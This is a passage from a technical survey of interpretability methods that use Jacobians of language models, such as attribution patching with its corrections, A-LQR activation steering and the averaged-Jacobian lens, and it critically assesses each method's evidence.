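Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. In the earlier example of two tokens whose attention scores differ by 4, lowering the favoured token's score by 4 reduces its weight by 0.482, but the gradient estimate of the reduction is only 0.071. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for the new query or key (the vectors from which attention computes its scores) and using the gradient only for everything after the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this correction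 accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the predicted total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

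Saturation matters more for some interventions than for others. A token with a small attention weight α gains substantial weight only if its score rises by about ln(1/α), which is about 4 for a weight of 0.018. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that ordinary swaps kept 90% of their effect when attention weights were frozen. Changes in attention weights mattered much more for swaps in directions learned through training. A gradient that predicts ordinary swaps well could therefore fail on swaps in learned directions.

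### Second-order corrections

The curvature of the network is the main source of error according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion,

½ δᵀ H δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. One additional backward pass gives this term without computing H itself. For large swaps they divide the path into several steps and recompute the gradient and the curvature at each one. In the attention example, the second-order estimate is a fall of 0.207, and five steps give 0.481, almost exactly the true 0.482. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that a gradient taken halfway along the path also comes close to the real effect. Here it would give 0.420.

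Most of the curvature that makes gradients unreliable is in later layers. The curvature of a neuron's activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the final score, so one can't tell from the component alone whether its gradient is reliable.

Zhang and Wang measured the error for the five components with the largest real effects in each task, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The table gives some of their results. In the names task, the model must choose the right one of two people mentioned in a sentence, and in the facts task it must recall a fact.

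| Model and task | Gradient only | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

For GPT-2 and Llama on the names task, curvature explains most of the error. In Pythia-410M the swap is so large that a single second-order step makes the estimate worse.

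The explanation fits the facts task much less well. Adding up gradients along the whole path must give the exact effect if the steps are short enough, yet five steps barely reduce the error. Integrated gradients, which adds them up differently, left an error of 40.6% in Gemma with ten steps, almost the same as the 40.7% in the table. If both sums have converged, the gap between the estimates and the measured effects has a cause other than curvature, such as a difference in how the two were computed. The other possibility is that the score changes so abruptly between steps that both methods miss it.

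Poor estimates of effect sizes can still rank components usefully. For Gemma on the facts task, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.72, despite the error of 52%. But individual components can be ranked far from their true position. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect, but the gradient estimate ranked it 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

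Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second-order term, relative to the first-order estimate, to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In another method, they estimate typical errors from a small number of real swaps. Kramár and colleagues use gradients only to decide which components to test first, then perform the real swaps, so the final result doesn't rely on the linear approximation. This procedure can still miss components that the gradient ranks too low.

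### Similarity of Jacobians across inputs

Attribution patching needs a new gradient for every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues wanted to compute one Jacobian per layer in advance and use it to steer the model on any prompt, treating the layers as a linear time-varying system. This can work only if a layer's Jacobians are similar across inputs, so the researchers measured their similarity.

For each of two Jacobians, let U hold the output directions with the m largest singular values, and let Σ be the diagonal matrix of those values. The similarity score is

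‖Σ₁ U₁ᵀ U₂ Σ₂‖_* / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖)

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the leading output directions coincide and have singular values in the same proportions, and 0 if all the leading directions of one Jacobian are at right angles to those of the other.

The study compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For unrelated prompts, the comparison score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, such as clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Qwen and Llama models showed similar patterns. When the prompts mixed computer code with either Japanese text or prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, Jacobians from different groups were less alike than those from the same group, but still related.

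This is some of the most direct evidence that Jacobians at different inputs have a common structure, but the score ignores input directions. If one Jacobian maps only input direction v₁ to an output direction u, and another maps only a perpendicular direction v₂ to the same u, they score 1, although a perturbation along v₁ changes the output of only the first. A single dominant direction can also produce a high score. If two Jacobians each have leading singular values of 10 and 1, share the first output direction and have perpendicular second ones, they score 0.99. Gemma's Jacobians do have a few singular values much larger than the rest. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that one Jacobian predicts 80% of what another would.

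### Steering with feedback

The steering method, A-LQR, starts from two sets of prompts, such as benign and toxic ones. At each layer, the difference between the two sets' mean activations gives a direction v, and the dot product of v with the current activation measures how strongly the feature is present. The method sets a target for this dot product and uses the Jacobians to compute which vector to add at each layer, balancing the distance from the target against the size of the additions. During generation, it measures the actual activation at every layer and scales the next addition by the remaining error.

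Skifstad and colleagues also tested their upper bound on how far the activations can stray from the planned path. They set its constants from the largest deviations from linearity in sampled runs, and ten test runs stayed within the bound. This is a mild test, because a bound set from the worst observed error will usually hold on similar runs, however large that error is. Comparing the deviation from linearity with the change that the Jacobian predicts would be a better test of accuracy.

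On 1,000 prompts from a standard toxicity test, steering with A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.16% to 0.18%. The best competing method, Mean-AcT, reached 0.50%. But A-LQR raised the perplexity of the generated text, as measured by another model, from 8.95 to 12.26, while Mean-AcT lowered it slightly, to 8.70. In Llama-3-8B, A-LQR reduced toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% and raised perplexity from 6.74 to 8.35.

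The score on a test of common misconceptions was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. A-LQR raised this score from 48.6 to 67.8 in Gemma-2-2B and from 55.3 to 84.7 in Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 82.8% to 75.4%.

These results are weak evidence that the linear model is accurate, because feedback can compensate for a poor model. Suppose a deviation from the target grows by 20% per layer, but the controller's model predicts that it shrinks by 20%. Starting from a deviation of 1, the controller adds −0.8, which would bring the deviation to zero if the model were right but actually leaves it at 0.4. If the controller measures again at every layer, the deviation falls to 0.16, then 0.064, and to about 0.01 after five layers. If it fixed all its additions in advance, it would add nothing after the first layer,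 and the deviation would grow back to 0.83 by the fifth.

Something like this may have happened in Gemma. On adversarial prompts and prompts in other languages, the linear approximation's errors grew and the bound loosened, but the tracking itself remained stable. Sussillo and Barak gave their linear systems a harder test by running them for 20 simulated seconds with no further measurements of the full network.

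Comparing A-LQR with S-PID is a better way to judge what the Jacobians contribute. Skifstad and colleagues built S-PID to pursue the same targets with live feedback but without Jacobians. In the main toxicity test on Gemma-2-2B, S-PID reached 0.80% with a perplexity of 11.68, so the Jacobians seem to help. Results were more mixed in a separate test on highly toxic prompts. At mild settings, S-PID usually reduced toxicity more than A-LQR did at the same setting. At stronger settings, S-PID's text became repetitive in most models, while A-LQR's remained more varied.

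The two controllers differ in more than their use of Jacobians, since only A-LQR explicitly limits the size of its additions. Running A-LQR with every Jacobian replaced by the identity matrix would separate these effects. If it steered just as well, the skip connection and the feedback would be enough to explain its success.

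## Jacobians averaged over many contexts

A Jacobian taken at one prompt reflects both how the model generally handles a vector and how it handles that vector in that prompt. Researchers have mainly tried to isolate the general part by averaging Jacobians over many prompts. Hernandez and colleagues computed a separate average for each relation, using eight Jacobians each time. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which they averaged Jacobians across 1,000 passages of general text and used the result on every input. Most of their experiments are on Anthropic's own models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

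### The Jacobian lens

For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}]

Averaging the Jacobians over prompts, source positions t, and target positions t′ at or after t gives one square matrix per layer. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 such pairs of positions, and the source and target are the same in only 128 of them. For Sonnet 4.5, the derivative stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

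To read an activation, they replace all later layers with this matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U, the model's own matrix, converts a final vector into vocabulary scores, so the output is a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

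Each token also has a lens vector, a row of W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this vector is exactly the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. This is exact only for the average effect of adding the same small vector in every context. For example, adding 0.01 to Swish inputs of −1, 0 and 2 raises the mean output by 0.0055, as the mean slope of 0.55 predicts. But the three outputs rise by about 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.011, and we can't tell from the mean slope which input responds most.

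### A derivative applied to a whole activation

A Jacobian predicts the effect of a change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation and adds no constant. A normalized sublayer's true Jacobian, multiplied by its own activation, omits everything the sublayer adds. Averaging largely avoids this particular loss, because nearly all the Jacobians in the mean come from other activations. It doesn't supply the missing constant. If h̄ is the mean activation at the layer, then

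J_ℓ h = J_ℓ h̄ + J_ℓ (h − h̄)

The second term is a proper linear estimate of how the deviation from the mean affects later outputs. The first term is the same for every activation at that layer, but a proper linear approximation would use the mean final-layer vector instead. Apart from rescaling by the normalization, this wrong constant shifts a given token's score by the same amount for every prompt, but by different amounts for different tokens. Comparing one token's score across prompts is therefore safer than trusting the ranking of tokens for a single prompt.

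The score can also be interpreted as a measurement rather than a prediction. It is essentially the dot product of the activation with a token's lens vector, so it measures how much of the activation lies along a direction that tends to promote that token. Calculus doesn't guarantee that the highest scores belong to concepts the model is using, so this has to be tested.

### Comparison with other lenses

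Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how highly each lens ranked that concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets. Its lead was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens, which trains an affine map for each layer to match the model's final prediction, came last.

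The order reversed when they measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's weaker prediction an advantage, since a method trained to predict the answer tends to skip the intermediate steps. But it also makes the averaged matrix a poor replacement for the layers, because the matrix fails to reproduce the network's behaviour the way a linear system near a fixed point is supposed to.

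### Swaps

To test whether the model uses the lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Let V hold the lens vectors of two tokens as columns. The pseudoinverse V† gives the activation's coordinates along them, c = V†h. The new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two coordinates. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. They made this change at every token position and let the real model continue.

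Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about the web-spinning animal from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the other lenses' vectors succeeded substantially less often. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the swapped concept, and that the swaps don't work simply because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

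The same vector can also be used to change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. In a larger test with 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed more often when the original concept had only a small component along its lens vector.

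These experiments are much better evidence about directions than about linear prediction. On average, adding the vector for "ant" makes the model more likely to output "ant", and that is all the averaged matrix can predict. In the spider prompt, "6" became more likely because the later layers used the prompt's question to turn "ant" into "6". The average doesn't include that question. Predicting the new answer from a derivative would require the Jacobian for that prompt, and even that might fail for so large a change.

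### A small but influential part of the activation

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can usually express any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations, usually of at most 25 vectors, with nonnegative weights. They call the set of these combinations the J-space and compare its role to that of consciously accessible information in humans, though this comparison is controversial. The J-space component explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in activations than the same number of random vectors did.

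The J-space affected multi-step reasoning much more than this share suggests. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. The part of this vector in the J-space typically held 10 to 15% of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28%. The second rate fell to 6% when they kept the concept's lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, so most of the effect of swapping the rest also passed through the J-space.

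They also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of layers, excluding any that corresponded to likely next tokens. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a text barely declined. The ablation hurt performance on arithmetic word problems much less when the model wrote out its steps.

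### Variants and limits

Gurnee and colleagues froze the attention pattern, so that a perturbation could change what attention carries but not which tokens it attends to. The readouts were similar, and the lens directions sometimes had larger causal effects. Freezing may change the readouts little because a saturated softmax has a very small derivative, or because changes in attention differ so much between prompts that they cancel in the average. In either case, the lens would contain little about what determines where a model attends.

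The lens also needs little data. With ten prompts it already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and using up to 1,000 improved it modestly. Ten prompts contain 1,280 source positions, so even the ten-prompt lens averages many Jacobians, but the quick convergence suggests that these Jacobians share a substantial component.

The basic lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. Some readouts make no sense to a human, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In the last few layers, the lens just gives the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also lists the single-token restriction and the limited range of layers as weaknesses. It adds that the logit and tuned lenses are largely unsuitable for interventions. That claim is too strong, because the swap experiments compared all three lenses and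 found a difference in success rates.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the failure in early layers comes from the model or from the lens. The lens vectors there occupy a small subspace, which fits the low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts found for products over many layers. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests a reason for the failure. They replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

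A derivative can easily miss such a distinction between countries. Ordinary text supplies the pure embedding of one country or the other, and a small step from either one toward the other has almost no effect on the later layers. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't help if nearly all of them lie far from the threshold. The early Jacobians could then omit directions that the model uses to tell countries apart.

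Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the work outside Anthropic in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They built the lens for Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 200 Wikipedia passages, and it recovered intermediate concepts on the same six kinds of task. They did not compare it with the logit lens or repeat the swaps and ablations, so their results support only the readouts.

### What survives the average

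Ostrow and colleagues start from the fact that the mean of several matrices need not resemble any of them. Suppose one Jacobian stretches two perpendicular directions by factors of 4 and 1, and another stretches them by 1 and 4. Each stretches one direction much more than the other, but their mean stretches both by 2.5. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open language models, from the middle of the model to its last block and one token ahead. When they plotted the matrices by their 100 largest singular values, the mean lay apart from the individual Jacobians.

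To find out what the average retains, they follow one direction through it. Let K_{c,τ} be the Jacobian in context c from a position at layer ℓ to the final layer τ tokens later, and let v be a vector of length one. They define three quantities:

- The magnitude a(v) is the average length of K_{c,τ} v over all contexts and lags.
- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging the responses over lags within each context.
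- The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the fraction of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

Multiplying them gives the length of J v, where J is the averaged Jacobian. The leading singular value of J is therefore

σ₁(J) = max over v of a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

For example, suppose a perturbation produces responses of 4 and 2 at two lags in one context, and −3 and 1 in another, all along the same output direction. The average length of the four responses is 2.5. Averaging over lags gives 3 and −1, whose average length is 2, so the lag coherence is 0.8. Averaging these over both contexts gives 1, so the context coherence is 0.5 and the lens retains 1 out of the original 2.5.

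A perturbation that affects a whole passage's topic could have high lag coherence, while one that affects whether the next word is a noun or a verb would have low lag coherence. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" could reverse the effects of later statements and so lower their context coherence. The lens loses such effects even when they are strong in each prompt.

The magnitude a(v) averages the factors by which later layers amplify a perturbation, which links the lens to finite-time Lyapunov exponents. The lens favours directions of strong growth (Lyapunov modes) whose effects are consistent across positions and contexts. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the middle layers the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some of this amplification comes from how the lens works, because the averaged Jacobian gives more weight to directions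 with large downstream effects.

The formula would hold for any collection of matrices, so it isn't evidence about transformers. It also doesn't explain why the J-space contains so little of the variance in activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the average can contain almost none of that variance or almost all of it, so their theory is compatible with a share of 90% as well as one below 10%.

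Lag coherence may also matter less in language models than the theory suggests. Ostrow and colleagues average only over positions from the next token onward, while the original lens also includes the effect on the same position. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they used only the same-position effect. Every direction has a lag coherence of 1 when there is only one lag, so lag coherence can't have determined which directions that version selected.

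### A task with a known answer

Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on a hidden Markov model, a random process observed only through its outputs. It has three hidden states, each a position on a ring, which has eight positions in the basic version. At each time step, each state moves a fixed number of positions plus a small random offset with probability λ, and otherwise jumps to a random position. About 20% of tokens show all three positions, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, one must remember the positions in the last non-blank token and work out how the states have moved since.

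The optimal method is a Bayes filter, whose equations are known. It represents its belief about a ring as a complex number m. After a blank token,

m_t = α m_{t−1}

and after an informative one, α multiplies the newly revealed position instead. The absolute value of α reflects how quickly the information becomes unreliable, and its angle reflects how far the state moves per step. The effect of an informative token on the belief τ steps later is α^{τ+1}, until the next informative token resets it to zero. All three factors of the theory follow from this.

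The researchers varied one factor at a time.

| What differs between the hidden states | Values | Resulting factor in the Bayes filter |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence λ | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Movement per step | 0, 2, 4 positions | Lag coherence 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Average of a key that can flip the displayed position | 0, 0.75, 1 | Context coherence 0, 0.75, 1 |

The last row is for rings with two positions, where the previous token was a key of +1 or −1. A key of −1 meant that the displayed position was the opposite of the true one. If both keys are equally common, their effects cancel exactly in the average, even though the information is equally useful in every context.

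The eight two-layer transformers trained for each version learned to predict as well as the filter. Their averaged Jacobians generally ranked the hidden states in the order the theory predicts. When persistence varied, the order was correct for every model. When movement varied, it was correct for every model at the first of the two layers tested and for all but one at the second. A random order of three states would be correct one time in six, so these results are very unlikely to be luck.

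They also tested their formula's prediction of when a stationary state overtakes a moving one in the ranking. For a moving state with persistence 0.95 that travels a quarter of the way around the ring per step, the formula puts the switch at a stationary-state persistence of about 0.65. In trained transformers, the switch occurred within about 0.07 of the predicted value across the speeds they tried.

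The measured context coherence didn't match the filter as well. The states' coherence values in the transformers were still in the predicted order, but they covered a narrower range. The value was much higher than predicted for the state with a predicted coherence of 0, and lower than predicted for the more coherent states. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased toward information that doesn't depend on context.

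The way they chose directions could also contribute to the mismatch. They fitted each state's direction by regressing activations on the true hidden position. At the first layer, the activation is just the embedding of the current token, but the key needed to interpret that token is in the previous one. When both keys are equally common, the embedding is uncorrelated with the true position, so the regression can find only noise. The fitted direction would then be little evidence of how the transformer handles that state. This can't fully explain the mismatch at the second layer, where attention may already have brought in the key.

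The task also suits linear methods unusually well. Between informative tokens, the optimal update is exactly linear, and the context coherence depends on a simple change of sign. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models. Their results show that averaging selects persistent, consistent effects when a process is built from such effects, but a language model's Jacobians may vary in less orderly ways.

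### The least-squares interpretation

Yan and colleagues interpret the lens as approximating a regression. They treat the average of the current and later final-layer vectors as a function of one activation. By Stein's lemma, the mean derivative of this function equals the regression slope if the inputs are normally distributed. On this view, the lens is close to the best linear predictor of what the model will represent later.

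Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with a few entries much larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving an exact expression for the gap between the regression matrix and the averaged Jacobian. They report that the gap is largest in early layers, where the lens works worst. But they compute total error by adding the mean squared error of the predicted vectors to the sum of squared differences between the matrices. These quantities generally have different units, and the sum is correct only if the activations have unit variance and are uncorrelated.

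The regression reading would still have a problem if activations were normally distributed, because later outputs depend on other tokens as well as on the chosen activation. Suppose an output is y = h + z, where h is the chosen activation, z comes from earlier tokens, and the two have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The derivative of y with respect to h is 1, but the regression slope is 1.8 because h also predicts z. Stein's lemma doesn't make the two equal, since y isn't a function of h alone.

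Yan and colleagues' measurements are useful regardless of this interpretation. They found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve one of a few positions that influence, or respond to, many positions. A score for how often the lens finds intermediate concepts, averaged over six tasks, rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they used only the strongest 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 when they used only the strongest 1%.

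They also expected that removing same-position pairs would leave the concepts and discard the next-token predictions, but both got worse, and the concept score fell to 15.0. Keeping only the same-position pairs gave 17.1. The two kinds of content therefore overlap more than the pattern of strong pairs suggested, and much of what the lens reads doesn't depend on effects at later positions. Yan and colleagues say the work is still in progress.

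### Coherent directions and fixed points

Ostrow and colleagues describe directions with a context coherence near 1 as roughly autonomous, because their effects don't depend on context. They suggest that transformers may handle contextual information through such dynamics, and that researchers could study transformers as dynamical systems, like recurrent networks. Their main evidence is the unexpectedly high coherence of one hidden state in the toy task. The other states in the same experiment had lower coherence, which is evidence against the suggestion.

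Coherent directions, like fixed points, can apply to many inputs, which is partly why fixed points are valuable. Adding a small vector along a coherent lens direction has a consistent effect on later outputs, much as the sentiment networks used the same line attractor for every review.

Unlike a coherent direction, a fixed point gives a testable prediction of where nearby states go. The averaged matrix maps layer ℓ directly to the end of the network, so it doesn't describe how states change in between, and it can't be applied again to its own output.

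Averaging each layer's Jacobian separately and multiplying the averages wouldn't solve this. Suppose two successive blocks have slopes of 2 and 0.5 in one context, and 0.5 and 2 in another. In both contexts a perturbation ends up at its original size, but each block's mean slope is 1.25, so multiplying the means predicts 56% growth. Averaging the end-to-end Jacobian preserves the blocks' combined effect but loses how their slopes were related in each context.

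The middle layers show a hint of more regular behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities among lens vectors changed little over a long range of layers. This is consistent with recurring dynamics, but the comparison ignores rotations, so the vectors could still turn from one layer to the next. Testing for recurring dynamics would require checking whether successive blocks act on the same directions in the same way, and Fernando and Guitchounts found mostly chance-level overlap between one block's output directions and the next block's input directions.

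The experiment with mixed country embeddings comes closer to a claim about where states go. Its abrupt switch resembles crossing a saddle in the three-bit memory network. But Gurnee and colleagues found the switch by running the model on a range of mixtures. The averaged Jacobian does not give the threshold or the outcome on either side of it.
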